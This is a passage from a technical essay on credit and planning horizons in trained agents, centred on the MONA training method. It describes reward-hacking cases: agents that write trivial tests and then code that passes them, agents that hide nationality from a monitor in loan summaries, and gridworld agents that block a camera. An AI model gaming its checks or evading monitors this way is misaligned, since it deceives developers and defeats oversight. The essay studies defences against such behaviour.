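If the developers removed the shared advantage and all credit from later turns, the coding agent's credit horizon would shrink to one call, but the agent could still plan all six blocks at the start of that first call. Researchers therefore have to measure the planning horizon separately, in the agent itself.

### Search, written plans and hidden lookahead

Agents look ahead in three main ways, and each needs its own measurement.

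| Kind of planning | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit search | A program simulates the next three calls for each possible edit | Read the search depth from the program's settings |
| Written plan | The agent lists its six blocks before it begins | Count the planned steps and check which ones the agent carries out |
| Hidden lookahead | While writing its first call, the network computes something about the final tests | Try to predict later behaviour from the network's internal activity, or alter that activity and see what changes |

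An agent can combine these, for instance by writing a plan and then searching for the best way to carry out its first part. Each measurement also needs a unit, because a search three steps deep covers three minutes of the coding agent's work if a step is one call, but an hour if a step is one block.

### Lookahead in the hidden computation

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are its hidden states. A probe is a small network that researchers train to predict something from these hidden states. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models that were writing out their reasoning on 12 kinds of task. From the hidden state at each token, the probes had to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. The researchers used Qwen3-32B and a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had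 trained on the same tasks with GRPO.

One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. When the models had one digit left to count, the probes gave the right answer a probability of 51%, no better than a guess. After the last digit, this rose to 94% for the larger model and 97% for the smaller one. The remaining digit was already in the prompt, so looking ahead by one count would have been enough to find the answer.

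Predictions of later tokens were also short-range. For the task-trained model, the probe's five best guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell after that. Early hidden states predicted the length of the reasoning well only on tasks where that length depends on the length of the question.

On general-knowledge questions, the hidden states contained an early hint of the answer. This hint was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to skip its reasoning, so it probably came from quick pattern-matching. The researchers still used it to shorten reasoning, by making Qwen3-32B answer immediately when the probe was confident after five tokens. This skipped the reasoning on 16% of questions in one common-sense test, and average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

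These probes could miss a plan whose outcome is still unknown. The coding agent might not know what the fault is but still plan to find it, repair it and run the tests. A probe for the final answer would not detect this plan, and a probe for tokens up to eight positions ahead would cover only 0.4% of one of the agent's calls.

A probe can also find too much, because a powerful one may work out the answer for itself. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided this problem by measuring mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. They compressed the hidden states from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, A. They did the same for the hidden state that produced each later token, B, and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together:

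I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the codes are unrelated, and 0.69 if there are two equally common codes that always match.

The researchers trained their own small models, built like the smallest version of GPT-3. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information about the model's later states fell to about a fifth of its initial level after ten tokens. When the task was to find a path between two points in a random network, with four or six points on the path, the information stayed high along the path. On the shorter paths, it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

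Models trained only to predict the next token showed this difference between the tasks, so how far they looked ahead depended on what the task required. Even the longer lookahead covered only a few tokens. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use their measure only for comparisons within a task, and it can't show that the model used the information.

The path-finding models also show that visible text is an incomplete record of planning. Every network had two correct paths and one decoy. When a model wrote out one correct path, its earlier hidden states contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The output did not reveal that second path. Written reasoning can be incomplete in the same way, since the early hints that Xu and colleagues found came before the model had written any argument for its answer.

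How far ahead a model plans may also change as it writes. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for 60 random guesses at people's heights. Hidden states predicted nearby guesses much better than distant ones. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, predictions improved as the list grew, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. The researchers' explanation is that models plan better from text they wrote themselves. Repetition could also explain the improvement, because the models always chose the most probable next token, which often leads to loops.

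All the models in these studies are small by late-2026 standards, so the results don't show the limits of what the strongest current models can do.

### Plans written before acting

Written plans are easier to compare because an experimenter can tell the agent how much to plan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of answering questions with database and search tools. A single-step agent chose one tool call, read the result and then chose the next. A full-horizon agent listed all its calls in advance, with placeholders for results it did not have yet. Software then ran the calls, and the agent replanned only if one failed.

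The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of the five sets of questions.

| Model | KQA Pro, full plan | KQA Pro, single step | GraphQ, full plan | GraphQ, single step | HotpotQA, full plan | HotpotQA, single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 57.2 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.1 | 91.2 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.4 | 84.8 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 61.5 |
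| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.8 | 87.0 | 74.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 | 51.9 |

Most of the differences between planning one call at a time and making a full plan are small, with large exceptions in both directions. Gemini did 17 points worse on GraphQ when it planned one call at a time. It got stuck repeating an identical call on 36% of those questions, which never happened with full plans. Qwen did 10 points better on HotpotQA when it planned one call at a time. Questions that needed longer chains of dependent calls were harder for both kinds of agent, and planning one call at a time generally didn't reduce the added difficulty.

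Agents that wrote full plans used far fewer input tokens. On KQA Pro, which has 27 tools, single-step agents used 2.7 to 4.7 times as many, because the software resent the tool descriptions with every query.

The labels describe how many calls the agent commits to before it gets feedback, which can differ from how far ahead it plans. In one transcript, the single-step Gemini agent wrote that it would gather facts about two film directors and then compare them, so it was planning at least two calls ahead, although it chose only one at a time.

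Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions and stable tools, and expect single steps to remain useful for exploration. The coding agent's job involves exploration if each repair exposes a new fault. A list of 120 calls written at the start would then go out of date quickly, but the agent could still plan the six blocks first and choose the individual calls later.

### Search to a set depth

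An agent can also test its options by simulating them. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. The agent knew where every link led, so its mistakes couldn't come from uncertainty about the world.

The researchers compared four strategies. The single-step agent took the link with the best immediate score. Beam search kept several partial paths but ranked them by immediate scores. The lookahead agent simulated a short way ahead before choosing. The researchers' own method, FLARE, searched a tree of possible paths, three steps deep by default, and used the results to revise the scores of the first links. It then took one step and searched again.

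Some questions contained traps, links that looked best at first but led away from the answer.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the agent chose the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step at which it first went wrong | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| How often it recovered from that mistake | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

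The strategies performed equally well when the researchers forced them all to begin with a correct link, and they all failed when forced into the trap. Looking ahead therefore helped mainly by improving the first decision.

Wang and colleagues also calculated what a limited search can cost. Suppose an episode has H steps, the search covers k of them, and no single reward is larger than R. In the worst case, the agent's total falls short of the best possible total by at least

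R × ⌊ (H − 1) / (k + 1) ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The bound comes from environments in which the important rewards always lie just beyond the search. For 120 calls and rewards of at most 1 point, a search 3 calls deep can lose at least 29 points, and one 20 calls deep at least 5.

This calculation counts all reward beyond the search as zero. A search can do much better if it ends with a good estimate of later reward, for the same reason that bootstrapping lets one-step updates carry credit across many steps.

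The paper's title claims more than its experiments show. Wang and colleagues assume that step-by-step reasoning amounts to choosing the action with the best immediate score. But a model that writes "if I rename this function, file 90 will break" is considering later consequences without a search program. The experiments show that choosing by immediate scores fails, but they don't measure how often reasoning models choose that way.

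### When a shorter plan is better

Looking further ahead helped when the agent knew where every link led. Agents usually have to predict the results of their actions, and their errors compound. Suppose the coding agent predicts the result of each call correctly 95% of the time, and each prediction depends on all the earlier ones. Its prediction of the state of the code would be right 36% of the time 20 calls ahead but only 0.2% of the time 120 calls ahead, so a detailed plan for the sixth block would be nearly useless.

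Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, made this trade-off exact. They distinguish the evaluation discount factor γₑ, which defines how well the agent has really done, from the γ that the agent uses for planning. Their agent observes n results of each action in each state, builds a model of the world from them, and finds the policy that is best in that model. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared with the truly best policy is at most

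R [ 1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ) ] + [ 2R / (1 − γ)² ] √( ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n )

R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. P is the number of policies that would be best for at least one possible behaviour of the world, given the rewards and the planning γ.

The first term is the loss from neglecting late rewards. It is (100 − 10)R, or 90R, when γₑ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second term is the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with γ. Its factor 2/(1 − γ)² is 200 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. Four times as much data halves this term, so the best planning horizon gets longer as the agent gets more data.

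P also grows with γ. At γ = 0, assuming no ties, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be best. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best once γ is close enough to 1. With more candidates, a bad policy is more likely to look good in the model by chance, which is the same problem as overfitting in other kinds of machine learning.

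Jiang and colleagues tested this on random worlds of that size. Raising γ always improved the policy's results in the agent's model. In the true environment, results improved at first and then got worse, and the best γ rose with the amount of data. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) reproduced the pattern and found that accurate prior knowledge about similar tasks made longer planning worthwhile.

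The result supports replanning when an agent's predictions are unreliable. It doesn't by itself justify a short credit horizon when an agent trains on real outcomes, because a full return contains no world-model errors.

### An "effective horizon" that measures search effort

Khetarpal and colleagues define the optimal "effective planning horizon" as the value of 1/(1 − γ) that minimizes this loss. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use "effective horizon" to mean how much trial and error it takes to find the best policy.

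Their definition starts from a simple algorithm. At each point in an episode, it tries every sequence of k actions. After each sequence, it acts at random until the episode ends, and it repeats this m times to get an average return. It then keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on. With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience. The effective horizon is

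H = min over k of ( k + log_A mₖ )

where mₖ is the smallest m that gives at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The experience needed is then T² × Aᴴ.

H can be much larger than the depth of the search. With three actions, k = 1 and m = 81, H is 1 + log₃ 81 = 5, although the algorithm tries only one action at a time. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that H is at most 10.2. That bound also uses k = 1, so the remaining 9.2 comes from about 25,000 random continuations of the game.

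These continuations run to the end of the episode, so they include late rewards. In one of the paper's examples, every correct action earns an immediate reward, and H is small. Moving all the rewards to the end leaves H unchanged, but a cut-off would then have to cover the whole episode to identify the right first action. A low effective horizon therefore doesn't mean a short credit horizon is enough.

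The researchers calculated H for 155 games and puzzles in which chance plays no part. In 104 of them, the best policy was to take the action that would score highest if all later actions were random. PPO found the best policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) then added chance by making the games repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. The same rule still came close to the best return in more than half of the games.

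Random tool calls almost never repair software, so the coding agent's developers would learn very little from random continuations. The definition also allows a pretrained policy to supply the continuations. Suppose the agent itself continues from each of two different first calls, and succeeds 60% of the time after one and 40% after the other. A few dozen attempts with each would usually show which call is better, without anyone simulating the 119 calls that follow.

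### How planning can outrun the credit horizon

An agent can learn to plan far beyond its credit horizon, for example by imitating people who plan. A model that predicts the next line of a good project plan has to reproduce some of the foresight behind it, as with the chess moves in the background section. Similarly, on a small scale, next-token training gave the path-finding models' hidden states information about later points on the path.

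An agent can also gain foresight from rewards that already contain it. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with foresight from optimization, which ordinary reinforcement learning produces by assigning credit for later outcomes to the actions that led to them. In MONA, foresight comes from the immediate reward, which includes the overseer's approval.

In the example of the renamed function that breaks file 90, an overseer who foresees the problem can give call 3 a low score, which teaches the agent to avoid the renaming even with a one-minute credit horizon. If the overseer misses the problem, training can discourage the renaming only by carrying the penalty back from call 90. Foresight from reward therefore depends on what the overseer can predict, while through foresight from optimization the agent can also learn about consequences that nobody predicted.

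An agent may also pursue a goal that it finds in its prompt. For example, developers might train it on thousands of single-call tasks, each with a different instruction, and reward calls that serve the stated goal. If the agent has learned to choose whatever serves the goal in the prompt, and a user then gives it a goal that takes two hours, it may plan the whole job, even though every reward in training came within a minute of the action. Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, whether the training episodes are short or long.

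### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

In his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training gives up much of the usefulness of reinforcement learning without removing its dangers. He points out that an approval score has to reflect where actions lead if it is to train a capable agent, so someone has to predict the consequences. When an agent sends an email, ordinary training can wait for the reply before giving a reward. A myopic overseer has to judge the email immediately, and may be unable to judge a strategy that no one has tried.

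Once approval does track consequences, it creates incentives like those of an ordinary reward. If an overseer approves whatever seems likely to gather the most berries, the agent learns to acquire anything that helps it gather berries. Ngo also showed how to turn approval into a reward. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. Define the reward as

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

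where the maximum is over the next actions a′. An agent that maximizes its long-term return values each action at its reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. Adding γ max M(s′, a′) back to R(s, a) gives M(s, a). The far-sighted agent therefore ranks actions exactly as the approval did, so any incentive in the approval exists in the equivalent reward as well.

The argument is strongest when it concerns manipulation. Suppose the overseer waits until call 18 to score calls 5 to 18, in order to judge them better. By then the code has passed the weak tests from call 5, and a fooled overseer approves of every call that contributed. The training program carries no reward backwards, but the overseer's delayed scores still reward earlier calls for a later result. Ngo calls this arrangement semi-myopic. It makes judging easier, but it again allows training to reward a scheme that takes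 several steps.

Defenders of myopic training accepted that it need not produce an agent that thinks myopically, and that perfect approval and perfect reward are interchangeable. Their case is about imperfect scores, where a small mistake in a reward can make a terrible strategy optimal because training favours any sequence of actions that exploits it. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling. A long, harmful scheme would also need the overseer's approval at many separate steps. Ngo answered that these judgements are not really separate, since one mistaken belief about where the scheme leads can affect all of them.

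The defenders also argued that an overseer could be more capable than the agent, for instance by using other AI systems or judging debates between them. Another suggestion was to reward the agent for doing what the overseer would have done, so that nobody scores the consequences of the agent's actions. A critic objected that imitating someone who plans may require learning to plan.

The two sides broadly agreed that their main dispute was whether an overseer can judge a step without estimating its consequences. This probably depends on the step. An overseer can use a simple rule to reject weak tests at call 5 without predicting anything, but choosing between two database designs requires considering what each would lead to. Ngo's argument is therefore convincing against anyone who expects myopic training to produce an agent that doesn't plan, and against approval based on predicted results.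 It is weaker where clear rules can rule out a harmful step.

### Distant rewards without planning

The reverse combination is a long credit horizon with little or no planning. In the four-state chain, training credits the choice at A for the reward at D. The finished policy can be a table with the entry "at A, move on". An agent that follows this table gets the distant reward without looking ahead to B, C or D, because training has already connected the first move to the reward.

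Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as planning in advance and storing the result in the network's parameters. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, a policy trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for an agent that used FLARE's search and 61.3% for an agent with neither. The trained policy ran no search program, but it wrote out its reasoning before acting, so it may have planned to some extent.

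The coding agent could likewise learn to run the tests before every edit because attempts that began this way succeeded more often two hours later. This habit would look like careful planning. To tell the two apart, researchers could change the consequences in a way that training never covered, for example by telling the agent that the tests now take an hour and that it has 30 minutes left. An agent that considers the consequences would skip the tests at once, while one acting from habit would start them anyway.

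## Training with credit cut at the step boundary

Developers can use MONA to produce an agent that plans ahead even though training never credits an action for anything that happens later. They shorten only the credit horizon and leave the episode and the step unchanged. If each turn is a step, the coding agent's credit horizon falls from two hours to one call.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way the developers would not want. They call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The coding agent's weak tests at call 5 and sloppy code at call 18 fit this definition, because the weak tests earn no extra reward unless the code exploits them, and the sloppy code would fail good tests.

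### One-step credit and approval

In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

Myopic optimization keeps only the first term. If the coding agent's only reward were the final test result, this would leave the first 119 calls with nothing to learn from. MONA therefore adds the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later:

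r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The approval can come from a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, and the agent may explain its action first. The overseer can commission a research project before scoring the action, but must not look at what the action led to.

The researchers run this with a standard policy-gradient program by cutting each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, adding the approval to each reward and updating the model as usual. One attempt by the coding agent becomes 120 episodes of one call each. Cutting up the attempts also removes the leak that bootstrapping caused in the weak-tests example, because a one-call episode has no later state whose estimated value the program could add.

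An agent trained this way can, in principle, be very capable. If the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, the immediate reward plus the approval equals the action's full value, so choosing the best action at each step is optimal. If the approval equals the expected later reward when a particular expert takes over, the agent does at least as well as that expert. For example, if the expert would finish the job 50% of the time after one edit and 70% of the time after another, the agent learns to always choose the second edit, whereas a perfect imitator would choose each edit as often as the expert does.

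Both results concern the reward as the developers wrote it. If that reward has a loophole and the approval comes from the policy that exploits it best, MONA will train the agent to exploit it too. The method protects developers only if the overseer's approval reflects what the developers want.

### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which parts of the future an agent has an incentive to control. They draw the training set-up as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has an incentive to use an action to control a quantity if a path runs from the action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts towards the action's objective.

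Call 5 changes the code, and the change persists through the following calls and affects the reward at call 18. Under ordinary training, that reward counts towards the objective for call 5, so the agent has an incentive to control every state along the way. Under MONA, the objective for call 5 contains only that call's reward and approval. By the theorem, the agent then has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action, the reward and the approval, but no later state or reward.

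The proof is only a few lines long because the diagram already contains the main assumption, that no arrow runs from a later state to the approval. The delayed scores in Ngo's semi-myopic arrangement would add such an arrow and restore the incentive.

The theorem covers only what training rewards. A model that had picked up a long-term goal elsewhere might still carry out a multi-step hack, although MONA would not reinforce that. The agent also still has an incentive to make each action look better to the overseer than it is.

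### Writing tests, then code

The two experiments with language models used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first. The researchers added no separate approval because the score for the first step already served that purpose.

In the first experiment, the model read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. In the next step, it wrote code, which the training program scored by the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. A fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score.

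An example with invented numbers shows how the same scores can create different incentives. It leaves out discounting and the length penalty.

| Tests the agent writes | Weighted test score | Code score | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the repeated test because it makes the next step easier. MONA gives both sets of tests the same credit.

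After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent behaved as expected from the example. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The length penalty probably strengthened the hack, since leaving out the sorting function saves eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary agent's code often just returned a constant.

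The researchers trained ten agents with MONA and ten with ordinary training, then checked their code against separate, high-quality tests. The ordinarily trained agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the tests they wrote themselves, but lower on the separate ones. Agents in both groups tried the hack during training, so MONA's advantage was not due to its agents never encountering it.

In this experiment, MONA removed the reward for weak tests but did not reward good ones, because the judge ignored coverage. The starting model's tests were mostly correct, if somewhat narrow, and the agent probably kept writing varied tests because training did not discourage them. A model that started with a strong habit of writing trivial tests might have kept it under the same scores.

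The starting model was also unusual because the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They did this because Gemini was already good at such problems, which left little for training to improve. They believe the instruction affected what the model tried and learned.

### Loan decisions

In the other experiment, the model summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The developers' stated aim was for the decision to ignore nationality. A monitor, another copy of Gemini, penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

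The researchers built the data so that an agent would earn less reward if it ignored nationality. Nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per answer.

MONA agents scored roughly as high as should be possible without using nationality. Agents trained the ordinary way scored well above that level, yet the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To confirm that they were using nationality, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including which answer counted as correct. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores did not change. Each method had five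 training runs.

The monitor had little effect on this result. In one experiment, a sign error made the monitor reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still passed the information on covertly. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

Another experiment tested whether the hack required two coordinated steps. In it, an untrained copy of Gemini made the decisions based on the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the agent's own decisions had only a small advantage over the untrained copy's, but the advantage grew as training continued. The agent had therefore first learned to write summaries that would influence almost any reader, and later learned to write and read them in a coordinated way.

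### Approval that looks at outcomes

Another version of the loan experiment kept the one-step credit horizon and changed only the source of the approval. A fixed model read the summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The hack returned because the agent learned to pass nationality to the fixed model. A one-step credit horizon therefore doesn't prevent multi-step hacks if the approval depends on the outcome of a later step.

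Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies each one to one call by the coding agent.

| How the overseer scores the call | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the job | The agent gets no credit for steps the overseer couldn't build on |
| Predicts whether it will help the agent finish the job | The call may look more useful than it is |
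| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and give it a high score without saying why |
| Finishes the job personally and scores the result | The call may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Lets the agent finish for real and scores the result | The incentives are those of ordinary training |

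They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it for their main language-model results. The full ranking is a conjecture that they left to later experiments.

### Sweeping the horizon in a gridworld

Two-step episodes allow only two credit horizons, one step or the whole episode. Experiments on the range in between used Camera Dropbox, a simple simulated world on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed in adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so the agent can score almost twice as much by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

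The researchers varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps over which the agent maximizes reward, from 1 (MONA) to the full 50. They computed the approval from a policy that pushes in one box and stops, then added random noise to simulate a less reliable overseer.

With accurate approval, one-step training produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made hacking more common. With noisy approval, agents with short horizons often failed to push in any box. More agents solved the task as intended as the horizon grew, but at still longer horizons agents began to block the camera. Some horizons gave good performance without hacking even when the noise was large.

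This middle range exists because the hack takes longer than the honest solution. Suppose there is no approval, the agent can push a box into the hole in 8 moves, and the full hack takes 20. A horizon of 5 moves covers only the cost of moving. A horizon of 10 also covers the reward for the 8-move solution, which is worth 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 points. A horizon of 20 covers the hack as well, and the agent chooses it because it is worth 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 points.

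A variation of the experiment supports this explanation. It used four partly transparent boxes, and the agent had to place one, two or three of them in front of the camera to block it. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

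Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. But they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval, so having a bad overseer can be worse for safety than having none.

The researchers also trained neural networks on this task with PPO. In one test, they started from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. Because the agent was already using the hack when training began, this test is stronger evidence than the other comparisons that MONA changes the incentive.

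In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the gridworld results using the original team's released code and data. The table gives the share of attempts at the end of PPO training.

| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Solved the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original training runs, not from a new full-scale PPO run. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which calculates values for every state in a table.

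The new part of Heath's work replaced the accurate approval with the difference between the outputs of two small models trained on sample attempts. One model predicted the intended behaviour and the other predicted hacking. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it solved the task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually achieves nothing has little opportunity to hack, so this result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

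### Horizons between one step and the whole episode

Farquhar and colleagues give a formula for the intermediate horizons. M is the optimization horizon in steps, and the agent maximizes

E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ] + approval(sᵢ₊ₘ₊₁, aᵢ₊ₘ₊₁)

where the sum runs from j = i to j = i + M. As printed, it therefore contains M + 1 rewards. Elsewhere in the paper, M = 1 means MONA, with a single reward. Ending the sum at j = i + M − 1, and taking the approval for the last action in the sum, would make the formula agree with this. Heath's version of the objective does stop after the stated number of steps.

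The extra reward hardly matters at a horizon of 20 calls, but at M = 1 it would defeat the purpose of cutting credit at the step boundary. In the test-writing experiment, a sum of two rewards would cover both the tests and the code, as in ordinary training.

Under the formula, credit drops to zero at the cut-off, whereas discounting reduces it gradually. The table compares a 20-call cut-off that has no discounting inside it with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per call, for which 1/(1 − γ) is also 20.

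| Delay between action and reward | Weight with a 20-call cut-off | Weight with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 calls | 1 | 1 |
| 19 calls | 1 | 0.38 |
| 20 calls | 0 | 0.36 |
| 100 calls | 0 | 0.006 |

Even with the small weight in the last row, a large enough reward or penalty can decide what the agent does. A 200-point penalty 100 calls later counts for about 1.2 points, which outweighs an immediate gain of 1 point. A 200-point payoff from a long scheme counts equally. A cut-off removes both, so developers who use it to block distant schemes also lose the deterrent effect of later penalties unless the approval supplies it, as with the skipped checks earlier.

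Even a sharp cut-off doesn't fully isolate an action from later rewards once the horizon exceeds one step. Suppose the horizon is two calls, with no approval. At call 5, the coding agent opens one of two files:

- File Y lets it earn 0.5 points at call 6 and nothing afterwards.
- File X lets it earn either 1 point at call 6, or nothing at call 6 and 3 points at call 7.

At call 6, training counts the rewards from calls 6 and 7, so an agent that has opened file X learns to wait for the 3 points at call 7. But the objective for call 5 counts rewards only through call 6, and an agent that waits at call 6 earns nothing from file X by then. The agent therefore learns to open file Y at call 5 and ends up with 0.5 points instead of 3. If the 3-point reward did not exist, the agent would take the 1 point at call 6, and file X would be the better choice at call 5. The reward at call 7 thus changes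 the agent's choice at call 5, even though it is outside that call's horizon.

The effect can pass through a chain of calls, because what the agent does at call 7 depends on the reward at call 8. Farquhar and colleagues say the results are hard to predict, though probably more benign than those of optimizing for the distant rewards directly. With a horizon of one step, the problem disappears because the objective for call 5 doesn't include call 6.

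The gridworld experiment doesn't test this coupling. Farquhar and colleagues describe its method as equivalent to the M-step formula, but the method replans at every move and assumes that later moves will be planned only up to the end of the current horizon. In the example, an agent using this method would open file X expecting 1 point, then look one call further and wait for the 3 points.

### When a longer horizon earns less

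Farquhar and colleagues show that a longer horizon does not always increase the reward an agent collects. In their example, the agent chooses between two paths and follows the chosen one for three steps. The upper path gives 1, −10 and 100 points, and the lower path gives −1, 10 and −100. The example has no approval or discounting.

| Horizon | Upper path, as the agent sees it | Lower path, as the agent sees it | Choice | Actual total |
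|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 steps | 1 − 10 = −9 | −1 + 10 = 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 steps | 1 − 10 + 100 = 91 | −1 + 10 − 100 = −91 | Upper | 91 |

The one-step agent gets the best total only because the first reward happens to favor the same action as the last. Optimizing over the full episode always gives the highest possible total, but lengthening the horizon to anything less than the full episode can lower it.

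The same kind of luck can also make an agent less safe. If writing weak tests happened to raise the score for call 5, one-step training would reinforce it. The agent could then learn to exploit those tests at call 18, even though training never credited call 5 for the later gain. Farquhar and colleagues therefore could not prove that a short horizon rules out hacks that span many steps. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, since few harmful strategies both look good at every step and fool the developers at the end.

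### Longer episodes and single-step hacks

The evidence from language models is limited to two-step episodes. The researchers also tested much longer episodes, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents sometimes tried to cooperate but went back to competing under both methods, so the experiment could not show whether MONA makes a difference. In the coding agent's job, an overseer would have to judge 120 steps, and the two-step results don't show how errors in those judgements would add up.

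MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that no overseer understands. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low score. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time, and recommended better monitoring first. They intended MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

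MONA also does not help against a hack that fits within one step. In the test-writing experiment, the model could pass its tests by writing code that recognizes each test's input and returns the expected answer. The reward arrives in the same step as the code, so MONA reinforces this hack just as ordinary training does. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step small enough to judge accurately.

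## Why a short credit horizon over coarse steps may not be myopic

Cutting off credit at the step boundary does not limit credit within the step. If a step is a block of 20 calls, a reward at the end of the block reinforces a call that the coding agent made 19 minutes earlier, so training can teach any scheme that fits inside the block. Developers could still truthfully describe this as one-step training with γ = 0.

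### What a block's reward reinforces

Let a₁ to a₂₀ be the calls in a block, and let hᵢ be everything the agent has read and written before call i. The probability that the block goes exactly as it did is a product, with one factor for each call the agent chose and one for each tool result the computer returned. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(block) = Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | hᵢ) + Σᵢ log P(resultᵢ | hᵢ, aᵢ)

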